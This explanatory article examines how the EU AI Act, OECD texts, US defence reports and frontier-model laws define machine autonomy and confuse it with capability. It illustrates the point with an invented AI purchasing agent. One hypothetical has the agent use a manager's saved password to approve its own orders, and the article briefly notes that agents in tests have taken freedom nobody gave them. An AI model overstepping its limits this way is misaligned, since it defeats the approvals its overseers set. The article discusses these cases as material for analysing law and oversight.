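# How AI laws, defence directives and standards define autonomy, and what happens when they confuse it with capability

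## What autonomy means, and how it differs from capability

In engineering and law, autonomy means the degree to which a machine acts without human involvement. Legislators, defence ministries and standards bodies use the term to define which machines a rule covers, such as cars that drive themselves, weapons that select their own targets and, more recently, AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer. A company whose product counts as autonomous may need a licence or a human supervisor that it would not otherwise need.

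The word "autonomous" has two meanings: a machine can do a job without help, or someone has left it alone to do the job. The difference rarely matters in everyday speech, since people tend to leave a machine alone once it can manage. But an owner can forbid a machine to do a job it does well, or leave it alone with a job it does badly. A legal definition that covers one of these cases will often miss the other.

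Philosophers use "autonomy" differently, to mean a person's capacity to govern their own conduct by reasons and to answer for it. Battaglia (2026) argues in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* that machine autonomy resembles this only superficially, because a machine cannot take part in the exchange of reasons and blame that personal autonomy depends on. Definitions of machine autonomy concern how a machine operates, so a machine can meet them without having a will of its own.

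### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, a 2013 paper by the robotics researchers Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, traces autonomy to Greek roots that together mean self-government, and identifies two senses in ordinary use. Self-sufficiency is an entity's capability to take care of itself, as when French speakers call someone who can live independently *autonome*. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in a politically autonomous region. Having one does not guarantee the other, since a region can have its own parliament and still depend on money from the capital.

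The same holds for robots. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) illustrates self-sufficiency with the Roomba, which vacuums a room without assistance, and self-directedness with the Mars rovers, which had very little of it. The early rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. A failure on Mars would have been very expensive and NASA did not fully trust the rovers' abilities, so a sizeable team on Earth managed them in detail.

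Bradshaw and colleagues call it under-reliance when human practice or policy prevents a machine from acting even though it is competent to do so. The opposite error, over-trust, is letting a machine operate freely in a situation that exceeds its abilities. Over-trust is more worrying for anyone drafting a safety rule, and it is easy to overlook because the danger comes partly from the machine being bad at its work. A definition that covers only highly capable machines would exclude such machines.

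Ability also depends on the task. A thermostat controls the temperature of a living room without help, and Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is made small enough. Their example is the DARPA Urban Challenge, a US government competition for driverless vehicles. Some entries could follow a road but not deal with traffic. Such a car is "semi-autonomous" if the task is city driving, but fully autonomous if the task is following an empty road. A legal definition based on what a system can do "autonomously" therefore means little unless it specifies the task and the conditions.

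### A scale of who decides and who acts

Many later definitions arrange autonomy in levels, a practice that comes largely from Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 study, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. They reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and the arms and sensors on them. They thought a fully autonomous robot was out of reach for such work at the time, so they set out ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer, which would give some of the same benefit. Their original table ran to three pages and showed the steps of both parties side by side. Most readers know it from a condensed list, which runs roughly as follows.

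| Level | Division of the work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | The computer presents all the options |
| 3 | The computer cuts the options down to a few |
| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer acts unless the person vetoes within a set time |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
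| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and decides whether to inform the person |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts without regard to the person |

The scale starts by measuring how much of the work the computer does, then shifts to measuring how much say a person has. Between levels 1 and 4, the computer takes on more of the thinking, as it finds options, narrows them down and picks one. From level 5 upwards, its share of the work hardly changes, but the person's say shrinks from approval to a veto, then to a report afterwards, and finally to nothing.

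Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a machine at level 6. It finds the options, selects one and starts the action, so it is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency. But it acts at a person's direction and subject to that person's consent, so it has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness. A single score of six out of ten averages these two different results. They add that Sheridan and Verplank meant the scale for "a single elemental decisive step", and that later researchers extended it to whole systems and missions.

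The Defense Science Board, an independent committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, urged the Pentagon in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) to stop using levels of autonomy. One of its reasons was that a system carries out several functions simultaneously, some under close human control and some not, so it can be at several levels at once.

The board had more difficulty with the word itself. Its 2012 definition made autonomy "a capability (or a set of capabilities)" that lets a system's action be automatic or, within programmed bounds, self-governing. Four years later the Defense Science Board (2016) wrote that autonomy results from "delegation of a decision to an authorized entity", which makes it a matter of permission. But two sentences after that, it made autonomy depend on a "capability to independently compose and select" possible courses of action. The 2016 passage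 can be read as requiring both permission and capability. The board expressly excluded systems that follow prescriptive rules without deviation, which it called automated, so a rule-following machine does not qualify even if people leave it to run alone. The board did not say whether a capable planning system that must wait for approval is autonomous. It had seen the distinction between ability and permission, since it cited the article by Bradshaw and colleagues on the next page.

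### Capability, delegated authority and human oversight

Two plainer terms avoid the problem. Capability is what a system is able to do, whether or not anyone lets it. Delegated authority is what people have allowed a system to do without asking them first. People set this authority through permissions, tools, limits and approval steps.

Capability is close to self-sufficiency. Delegated authority is narrower than self-directedness because it refers to something people have done. Someone granted the authority on a particular date, usually in a contract or a settings page, and an inspector can look it up. Bradshaw and colleagues observe that only people decide how to delegate authority to machines and bear responsibility for the outcome. One AI system can now hand work to another, but a person still granted the original authority.

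Human oversight is a person's ability to follow what a system does and to approve, correct or stop it. It can vary separately from delegated authority, so giving a system more authority doesn't always mean less oversight. For example, a system may act without asking while a supervisor watches a live record with a stop button at hand. A system that asks before every step may still have little oversight if the person approving its requests has no time to read them. Battaglia, drawing on the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, notes that a person can be in the control loop and able to influence part of what a system does without meaningfully guiding it, which also requires knowledge and opportunity. In a subtler case described by Johnson and colleagues, the computer filters the options and the person has no other way to learn what they were, so the person's choice from the list may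 count for little.

### One purchasing model in four arrangements

A software example of these terms involves an AI agent, which is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it takes several steps towards a goal and acts on other systems. A tool is any software the model can operate, such as a web browser or a payment system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents more broadly, as software that includes one or more AI models and takes actions within some environment. The paper counts fetching information from a website as an action, so many chatbots would qualify.

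Suppose a firm's purchasing office uses a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write and to follow instructions. The model reads the stock records, compares suppliers' prices and works out what the firm should buy. The firm can set it up in several ways:

- (a) The model drafts purchase orders, and a person places them.
- (b) The model places the orders, and a person approves each one beforehand.
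- (c) The model places orders of up to 5,000 euros each with nobody attending, and passes larger ones to a person.
- (d) A much weaker model works under the terms of (c).

Cases (a) to (c) use the same model, which judges suppliers equally well in each. Only its delegated authority changes, and an administrator could move it from (a) to (c) in an afternoon and back the next morning. Case (d) keeps the same authority as (c), including the 5,000-euro limit, but uses a less capable model. That model might, for example, mistake a price per item for a price per box, and the error might not be noticed until the goods are delivered.

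On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, (a) is at level 4 and (b) at level 5. Arrangement (c) is at level 7 or 8, depending on whether the model reports every order or only those it is asked about, and it drops to 4 or 5 whenever an order exceeds the limit. Arrangement (d) is at the same levels as (c), although the risk to the firm is different.

Feng and colleagues, who propose their own levels based on the user's role, also treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability. They write that a highly capable agent may have to consult its user before every action, while a less capable one can work alone if its task is simple and well defined. So (d) need not be a mistake. If the weak model only reorders printer paper from a single supplier, it may do no harm for years.

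The details of a delegation matter as much as its main terms. For example, a limit of 5,000 euros per order, with no daily limit, lets the model commit half a million euros in a hundred orders.

Access to a system is a matter of delegated authority. The model in (a) cannot place an order because it has no login for the ordering system, but the firm can give it one without changing the model, so this is not a difference in capability between (a) and (c). Feng and colleagues use a separate term, agency, for this kind of access, so an agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, even if it runs all day unsupervised. A workable rule is that a difference between two cases lies in delegated authority if a new permission would remove it, and in capability if removing it would take further training or a better model. The distinction is less clear for tools that improve the work itself.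 A model that gets long sums wrong may do them perfectly once it can run a calculator, so a statement about what a model can do should include which tools it had.

### Three kinds of legal definition

A legislator who wants to prevent bad purchases that go through because nobody checks them would need a legal definition of "autonomous purchasing system", and could write one in at least three ways. The clauses below are invented.

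A capability test is a legal definition based on what a system can do without a person, for example "a system able to select a supplier and place a correct order without human help". A delegation test is based on what a system is allowed to do without a person in actual use, for example "a system whose user permits it to place orders without a person's approval of each order". A design test is based on what the maker designed or intended the system to do, for example "a system that its maker designed to place orders without a person's approval".

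The clauses classify the four arrangements differently. In the table, "gap" marks a system that poses the risk the rule targets but falls outside its definition, and "overreach" marks a system that meets the definition without posing that risk. The last column assumes that the maker sold both models as drafting aids and that the firm, on its own, connected them to its ordering system.

| Arrangement | Does a person check each order? | Capability test | Delegation test | Design test |
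|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Yes | Inside: overreach | Outside | Outside |
| (b) | Yes | Inside: overreach | Outside | Outside |
| (c) | No | Inside | Inside | Outside: gap |
| (d) | No | Outside: gap | Inside | Outside: gap |

The capability test excludes the weak model because its orders are so often wrong. Removing the word "correct" from the test would include the model, along with every script that can send an order form.

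The delegation test works best here, partly because the example suits it. In practice, the person in (b) may be approving four hundred orders a morning without reading them. The arrangement then poses the risk the law is meant to address but still falls outside it. Any firm can also avoid the law by adding an approval button. The test is also of little use to a regulator before a product is in use, because nobody has delegated anything yet.

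A design test classifies a product when it goes on sale, so makers can find out in advance which rules they have to meet. Its weakness is that users don't always follow the design. The Defense Science Board found in 2012 that troops had often used unmanned systems in ways the engineers had not anticipated. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". A statute that copied this wording would have the same weakness wherever the user, not the developer, decides how the agent runs.

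If the legislator is instead worried that a thief might copy a powerful model and remove every approval step, the law should cover the strong model even while it only drafts orders in arrangement (a). The capability test would cover it there, but the delegation test would not.

### Separable but not independent

Capability and delegated authority can vary separately, as the purchasing example shows, but each affects the other. Capability limits what people can sensibly delegate, and a major reason for making machines more capable is so that people can trust them to run unattended. Bradshaw and colleagues describe the designer's task as raising self-sufficiency and self-directedness together. A defender of capability tests could argue that if people will sooner or later delegate whatever a machine can do, a test of capability gives early warning of that delegation. The defender could cite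 David Woods and Erik Hollnagel's "law of stretched systems", quoted by Bradshaw and colleagues, which holds that people exploit any improvement in a system to work harder and faster. For example, a firm that finds nothing to correct in arrangement (b) for six months will start to consider (c).

The timing, though, is hard to predict. In 2012 the Defense Science Board found that the US military underused proven abilities of its unmanned systems, such as automatic take-off and landing. Military users had good reasons for caution and some bad ones, and a capability test would have been little help in predicting which functions they would hand over, or when.

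A capable system may also take freedom that nobody gave it, as developers have seen AI agents do in tests. Suppose the model in arrangement (b) finds a manager's saved password and uses it to approve its own orders. Its delegated authority has not changed, and the settings page still shows a person approving each purchase, but in practice it is running as in (c), but without the spending limit. Its self-directedness and delegated authority no longer match. This hardly ever happened with the Mars rovers, which did not look for ways around their engineers. The weaker model in (d) would be less likely to find the password or work out how to use it. So the more capable a system is, the less its written permissions show what it will actually do, unless the firm can also enforce them technically.

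## The OECD and EU definition of an AI system: "varying levels of autonomy"

A widely copied legal definition of AI comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries whose recommendations do not bind its members. The European Union adapted it for the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, whose rules for AI systems can apply only to products that meet the adapted definition. Both definitions use the word "autonomy" without explaining it.

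### From the OECD to the AI Act

The OECD's AI Principles of May 2019 described an AI system as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. A second sentence added that "AI systems are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy".

Member countries revised the text in November 2023, partly to cover systems such as ChatGPT, which produce content and whose objectives nobody fully specifies. The sentence on autonomy now stated that different systems "vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness" once they are in use. The OECD explains in a post on the changes that it dropped "operate with varying levels" because readers might have thought it described a single system whose autonomy changes over time, whereas the drafters meant to compare different systems.

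That correction makes sense if a system's level of autonomy is built in, as capability largely is. But the authority delegated to an AI agent does change over time, so the reading the OECD wanted to rule out describes agents fairly well.

The explanatory memorandum that the OECD (2024) published the following March does define autonomy, as the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement "following the delegation of autonomy and process automation by humans". "Can" refers to capability and "delegation" to permission, so autonomy seems to mean what a system is able to do once people have delegated a task to it. The definition doesn't settle how to rate a system that could do the task but isn't permitted to.

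The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which EU Monitor reproduces, mentioned "varying levels of autonomy" only in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. Its definition of an AI system relied on a list of programming techniques. During the negotiations, lawmakers dropped the list, moved towards the OECD's text and added autonomy to the definition. Article 3(1) of the final Act requires an AI system to run on a machine and to be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The system may adapt once it is in use, but does not have to. It must infer from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings.

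The EU kept the wording that the OECD had just abandoned and applied it to each system individually. On a strict reading, a single system can operate at "varying levels of autonomy" only if its level of autonomy changes.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that the definition did not change.

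### One sentence in Recital 12

The word "designed" makes Article 3(1) look like a design test. Recital 12 complicates this reading by describing AI systems as having "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some capability to run without people intervening. The recital is not binding, but courts can use it to interpret the article.

So one sentence joins the two meanings. How independently of people a system acts depends largely on what they have delegated to it, while its capability to operate without them depends on how good it is. The sentence also repeats "designed", so it could be the basis for a design test, a delegation test and a capability test.

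The "and" suggests that a system needs both independence and capability. In arrangement (b), where a person approves each order beforehand, the purchasing model has the capability, since it could choose a supplier and place the order alone. But a lawyer could argue that its actions are not independent, because each one needs a person's consent. A lawyer could also argue that a crude program that staff leave running unattended acts independently but lacks the capability.

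In nearly all such cases, courts don't have to choose between the two meanings, because the wording requires only "some degree" of each, and almost every system that can infer anything has that much. The wording sets a threshold but doesn't explain how to measure how much autonomy a system has, and another article of the Act depends on that measurement.

### What the Commission counts as independence

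The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) devote eight paragraphs to autonomy. They are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the EU has the final say on how to interpret the definition. The Commission describes a range from systems in which people perform every task through manually operated functions to systems "capable to operate without any human involvement or intervention", which it calls fully autonomous.

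The autonomy requirement excludes only systems designed to work "solely with full manual human involvement and intervention". The Commission gives no example, but a crane that moves only when its driver pulls a lever would presumably be excluded. Human involvement can also be indirect, as when people delegate tasks or supervise them through automated controls.

The guidelines give two examples of systems that pass. One needs a person to enter the input by hand but then generates an output that nobody controlled manually or "explicitly and exactly specified". The other is an expert system, a program that applies knowledge supplied by specialists. It passes if it can produce a recommendation on its own from a person's input, "following a delegation of process automation by humans". That wording is close to the OECD memorandum's, but the test is still whether the system can produce the output.

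This requirement is very easy to meet. A pocket calculator would meet it, since its user enters the numbers and does not specify the answer. The purchasing model meets it even in arrangement (a), where it only drafts orders and a person places them. The Commission has turned "independence of actions" into the ability to generate an output, which is a capability.

The calculator still falls outside the Act because it does not infer. The Commission writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", and its list of excluded software is based on limits to inference, although such software can run unattended for years. The list includes ordinary spreadsheets, chess programs that search ahead by fixed rules, and a forecast that uses last week's average temperature as tomorrow's. It also includes a system that uses machine learning to predict satellite traffic and allocate bandwidth, because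 the Commission regards this as a way of speeding up established optimisation methods.

A firm could therefore delegate a lot of authority to a program that isn't an AI system under the Act. Suppose the purchasing office replaces its model with a script that orders twenty boxes of paper whenever stock falls below five, and no person checks the orders. Recital 12 excludes systems that carry out operations automatically under rules defined solely by people, so the script doesn't count as an AI system, even though the model that only drafts does.

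The guidelines come closer to delegated authority when they discuss outputs. Under them, a recommendation, such as which candidate to hire, becomes a decision if it is "automatically applied", and a decision implies a process without human intervention. So the purchasing model makes recommendations in (a) and (b), and decisions in (c) when a purchase is below its spending limit. This doesn't affect whether the Act covers the model, because Article 3(1) accepts either kind of output.

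### Duties follow the intended purpose

Most AI systems, "the vast majority" according to the European Commission, carry no duties under the Act. The Act bans a few practices, requires some systems to be transparent to the people they interact with, and applies most of its duties to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs outside safety certification under certain EU laws. It is also high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, a closed list of uses in eight areas that include employment, law enforcement and border control.

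Autonomy plays no part in that classification, which is based on the field of use a system is designed for. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), put out for consultation in May, classification under Annex III depends only on whether the intended purpose includes a listed use, and human involvement "has no effect". The intended purpose is the use that the provider, roughly the maker or seller, states in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

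A provider may exempt a listed system from the high-risk class if, for example, the system performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares work for a person, provided that it does not profile people. A person's involvement may help to show that the task is of that kind. But the provider cannot exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". This closes the loophole in the invented delegation test for purchasing systems, which any firm could avoid by adding an approval button.

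All four purchasing arrangements are AI systems, including (d), where a weaker model places orders unattended. None is high-risk if the provider intends the product only for buying stock, because Annex III does not list that use. Checking a supplier's finances would not usually change this, since the draft leaves out systems that assess only companies. A transparency duty may apply. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from the industry foundation AAIF, explains that providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI, but that an agent that talks only to other machines needs no such notice. The duty would cover a model that negotiates with a supplier's sales staff by e-mail, but not one that orders through the supplier's software.

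If a provider sells the same four arrangements to personnel offices for screening job applications, all four are normally high-risk because recruitment is a listed use. This applies equally to the version that drafts a shortlist for a person to check and the one that rejects applicants without human involvement.

Some changes after the sale do affect the classification. If a personnel office buys a drafting aid for purchase orders and uses it for recruitment, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) warn that the office may take on the provider's duties, because it has changed the intended purpose. A purchasing office that moves the same product from (a) to (c) changes only the authority it delegates to the product, so the product stays outside the high-risk class.

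### Article 14 and the level of autonomy

Among the duties for AI systems, the degree of autonomy matters in Article 14, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them, with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". (Annex XIII also uses the level of autonomy, in the separate rules for general-purpose models.) Providers must either build in these measures or identify ones for the deployer, the organisation using the system, to put in place. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. A recruiter who approves rejections without reading them is therefore not exercising the oversight that Article 14 describes, even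 if they can override the system.

The article does not specify how to measure a level of autonomy, and the oversight required depends on which of the two meanings is used. If the level meant capability, the weak model in (d) would require less oversight than the strong one in (c), although both have the same freedom and the weak one makes more mistakes. The separate reference to "risks" could correct for this, but the level of autonomy would still be a reason to oversee the weak model less.

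Delegated authority fits the purpose better, but it makes the requirement circular. Each approval step a provider adds to meet the requirement lowers the system's delegated authority, and therefore the amount of oversight the article requires. A provider can avoid this by asking how the system would run in its intended use with no oversight measures, and fitting the measures to that. The European Commission comes close to this reading when it advises providers to consider the level of autonomy as they devise oversight "in the context of the intended purpose", but it gives no method or scale.

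Timing is also a problem, because the provider must settle or identify the measures before the sale and the deployer decides afterwards how much to delegate. Article 14 adds a fixed requirement for one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for police and border work.

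Article 14 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the European standards bodies had twice missed their deadlines for the technical standards that would show companies how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, lists the current dates as follows.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
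| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, including the definition of an AI system; the original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Prohibitions added in 2026; the duty to mark AI-generated content, for certain systems on the market before August 2026 |
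| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for every member state to have a supervised test environment for AI |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, including Article 14 |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

### Is the definition too broad or too narrow?

The definition covers simple software that endangers nobody, so critics can say it is too broad. The Commission counts e-mail spam filters as AI systems, along with early medical expert systems that drew conclusions from rules written by doctors. The usual reply is that a broad definition does no harm if duties depend on risk. This is right for the spam filter, whose provider has to establish that the filter is an AI system and then normally has nothing further to do.

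Complaints about the Act's burden often concern what it requires of systems once they meet the definition. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) accuses the EU of overregulation and of demanding too much from high-risk systems, and calls the changes of 2026 "more cosmetic than real". A narrower definition of autonomy would do little to reduce those demands, because a high-risk system such as a recruitment tool would meet almost any definition.

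The rules can still overreach through a system's intended purpose. In its draft, the European Commission proposes to treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if the provider presents it as suitable for a wide range of tasks and does not consistently exclude the high-risk ones. An office assistant sold for "any task" could then be high-risk even in a purchasing department that uses it only to draft orders for a person to place. The provider can avoid this by clearly limiting the permitted uses in all its material, but a line in the terms of service will not be enough if the advertising contradicts it.

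The opposite criticism is that the Act does not properly cover unattended agents. It has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* takes the view, which it describes as preliminary, that the existing definitions cover them. An agent therefore meets the definition easily, but high-risk duties apply only if its purpose is on the Act's high-risk list or it is part of a regulated product.

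The purchasing agent in (c) is a weak example of a gap because the Act mainly protects health, safety and fundamental rights, not firms from their own bad purchases. A better example is an agent that chooses tenants for a private landlord on its own, without scoring their credit. It could discriminate against hundreds of applicants before anyone checked its choices. Annex III covers public benefits, credit, insurance and emergency services, but has no entry for private tenancies.

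Defenders of the Act can answer that the list can be revised. The Commission reviews it every year and can add uses within the eight areas. Before adding one, it must consider, under Article 7, how far a system "acts autonomously" and whether a person can override it, among other things. These criteria concern how a system operates, so they are closer to a delegation test than anything in the definition. The landlord's agent could be added this way, because one of the eight areas is access to essential private services. A use outside all eight areas would need new legislation. Until the list changes, the high-risk duties do not apply to the landlord's agent, whether or not it asks the landlord to confirm every choice.

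The definition may also leave out some credit-scoring systems, even though credit scoring is a listed high-risk use. Banks have long scored borrowers with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The European Commission excludes systems that speed up or approximate established optimisation methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods", and treats many years of settled use as a sign that a system does only basic data processing. A bank could therefore argue that its scoring system is not AI, even if it refuses loans with no person involved. The argument might fail, because the exclusion is about optimisation and a credit score is a judgement about a person. But the outcome would depend on the mathematics, regardless of whether the bank had delegated the decision to the system.

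So the argument that a broad definition is harmless answers the objection about overreach, except for broadly marketed assistants. It doesn't answer the objection that there is a gap, because it relies entirely on a list that sorts systems without regard to whether anyone is monitoring them.

### Laws that copied the phrase

Several other lawmakers have adopted the OECD's definition, including its reference to autonomy. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, used the 2023 version almost word for word in its 2024 convention on AI. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, refers to various levels of autonomy and adaptability. California uses a version in which an AI system "varies in its level of autonomy", including in its 2025 law on the most advanced models.

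Texas kept most of the definition but left out autonomy, as Colorado had done in its 2024 act. The Texas law, in force since January 2026, covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs that can influence an environment. It is hard to think of a system that this definition covers but the EU's would exclude for lack of autonomy. That is good evidence that "varying levels of autonomy" adds little to a definition that already requires inference. The phrase could add something if lawmakers adopted a stricter meaning of autonomy, like that in the technical standard ISO/IEC 22989.

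Each of these laws relies on something else to decide what a system's maker or user must do.

| Text | Wording on autonomy | Main basis for duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "varying levels of autonomy" | Intended purpose |
| Council of Europe convention | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | Severity and likelihood of harm |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Various levels of autonomy (in translation) | Mainly the field of use |
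| California's 2025 law on advanced models | "varies in its level of autonomy" | Mainly computing power used in training |
| Texas's AI law | None | Mainly the developer's or user's intent |

### Federal definitions in the United States

The main definition of AI in US federal law, in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, follows the OECD's 2019 text but omits the sentence on autonomy. It covers a machine-based system that "can" make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives defined by people, which makes it a capability test with a very low threshold. All four purchasing arrangements meet this definition. President Trump's January 2025 order on AI policy (Federal Register, 2025) adopted it by reference.

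Congress had taken a different approach in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, which lists five alternative descriptions of AI. The first includes a system that "performs tasks under varying and unpredictable circumstances without significant human oversight". "Performs" describes what a system does in operation, so this is close to a delegation test. It would separate (c) from (b), at least if the person in (b) reads the orders before approving them. But the first description also covers any system that can learn from experience and improve when exposed to data, and the other four cover, among other things, software that solves tasks requiring human-like planning or communication. The model in (b) would meet one of those criteria, so the reference to oversight rarely determines whether a system counts as AI.

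On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). The existing legal definitions stay unchanged for now (Dickey, *AI by any other name*), so an agency may have to call a program super intelligence because it can make a simple recommendation from data. In ordinary use the new name suggests abilities far beyond a person's, but the definition requires hardly any. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026), a period that ended on 28 November. Only Congress can change the wording of section 9401.

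## Rules for the most capable AI models, which treat autonomy as a capability

The definitions of an AI system cover nearly all AI software, but a smaller set of rules applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models, often called frontier models. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, and companies build them into many products. Legislators worry that the best of these models could help someone make a biological weapon, carry out a large cyberattack or escape their developers' control. In these rules, autonomy is mostly an ability that evaluators test for, much as they test for knowledge of chemistry.

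### Annex XIII of the AI Act

The AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", a class meant for models that could do harm across the EU. These providers must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a consolidated text from July 2026, places a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent under the criteria in Annex XIII.

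The annex in Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists seven criteria. The European Parliament and Council's July 2026 amendments left them unchanged. One criterion is the "benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities of the model", including "its level of autonomy and scalability, the tools it has access to".

Article 14 uses "level of autonomy" for a finished system with an intended purpose, but Annex XIII uses it for a model that may not have a specific purpose yet. In the annex, the term can therefore hardly refer to what users allow the model to do. It most naturally means how much the model can do without help, which makes this a capability test.

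A model's access to tools is delegated authority, but the annex lists it under evaluations of capability. The AI Act Service Desk, which answers companies' questions for the Commission, writes that "the level of autonomy or tool use" can be decisive in a designation. "Tool use" could mean skill with tools or permission to use them. The difference matters for a company that publishes a model without tools, since its customers can add them in an hour.

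Two other criteria concern the number of users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The number of users measures how widely a model has spread, but not how much freedom those businesses give it.

### Loss of control in the EU Code of Practice

Providers can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Samwald, Bengio and colleagues drafted its Safety and Security chapter for the Commission. Providers that sign the code must always assess four risks, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control is the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down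 a model.

Providers look for such risks by working through lists of possible sources. One list covers capabilities, including operating autonomously, planning far ahead, evading human oversight, self-replicating and automating AI research. Another covers the model's circumstances, which the Code calls affordances, such as its access to tools and the level of human oversight (for example, the "degree of model autonomy"). Autonomy therefore means working without help in the first list, but working without supervision in the second.

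The Code uses one word for both ideas but sensibly lists them separately. Providers use these lists to identify risks, however, not to decide whether a risk is acceptable. For that, a provider sorts its model into risk tiers, which the Code requires it to define in terms of capabilities. The provider may add other measures, such as the model's tendencies, but doesn't have to. It could record that thousands of customers run its model unattended and still put the model in a low tier because it isn't capable enough for a higher one.

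The Code also requires evaluators to test a model with tools and supporting software that match its expected use. The model's measured capability therefore depends partly on what the evaluators expect customers to let it do.

Ordinary benchmarks are of little use for this work. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the Code. They found none on evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Providers therefore need specialised evaluations, many of which give the model a computer and a task instead of a question.

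### California and New York: oversight in the definition of harm

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses computing power and revenue to determine who must comply. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, and defines large developers as those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. Large developers have the heaviest duties.

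Human oversight comes up only when the law describes the harm it is meant to prevent. ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) gives the definition of "catastrophic risk". It is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than a billion dollars of damage. The model must do so in one of these ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
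- by carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

The clause on cyberattacks and crimes is close to a delegation test, because it depends on what people were doing while the model acted. Because of the word "meaningful", a court could decide that clicking through every approval without reading it is not meaningful supervision.

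The clause has an odd result when the person supervising the model is the criminal. If an extortionist uses a frontier model to threaten hospitals, the harm can count as catastrophic when the model acts by itself but may not when the extortionist reads and approves every threat, even though the hospitals lose the same amount.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for judging whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", as *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* reports. It doesn't require people who use a model to supervise it. So the law defines one kind of catastrophe partly by a lack of oversight, but developers watch for it by measuring capability.

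New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The earlier version, which Mondaq summarises, covered crimes that a model commits "without meaningful human intervention" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The amended act defines catastrophic risk the same way as California's law, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

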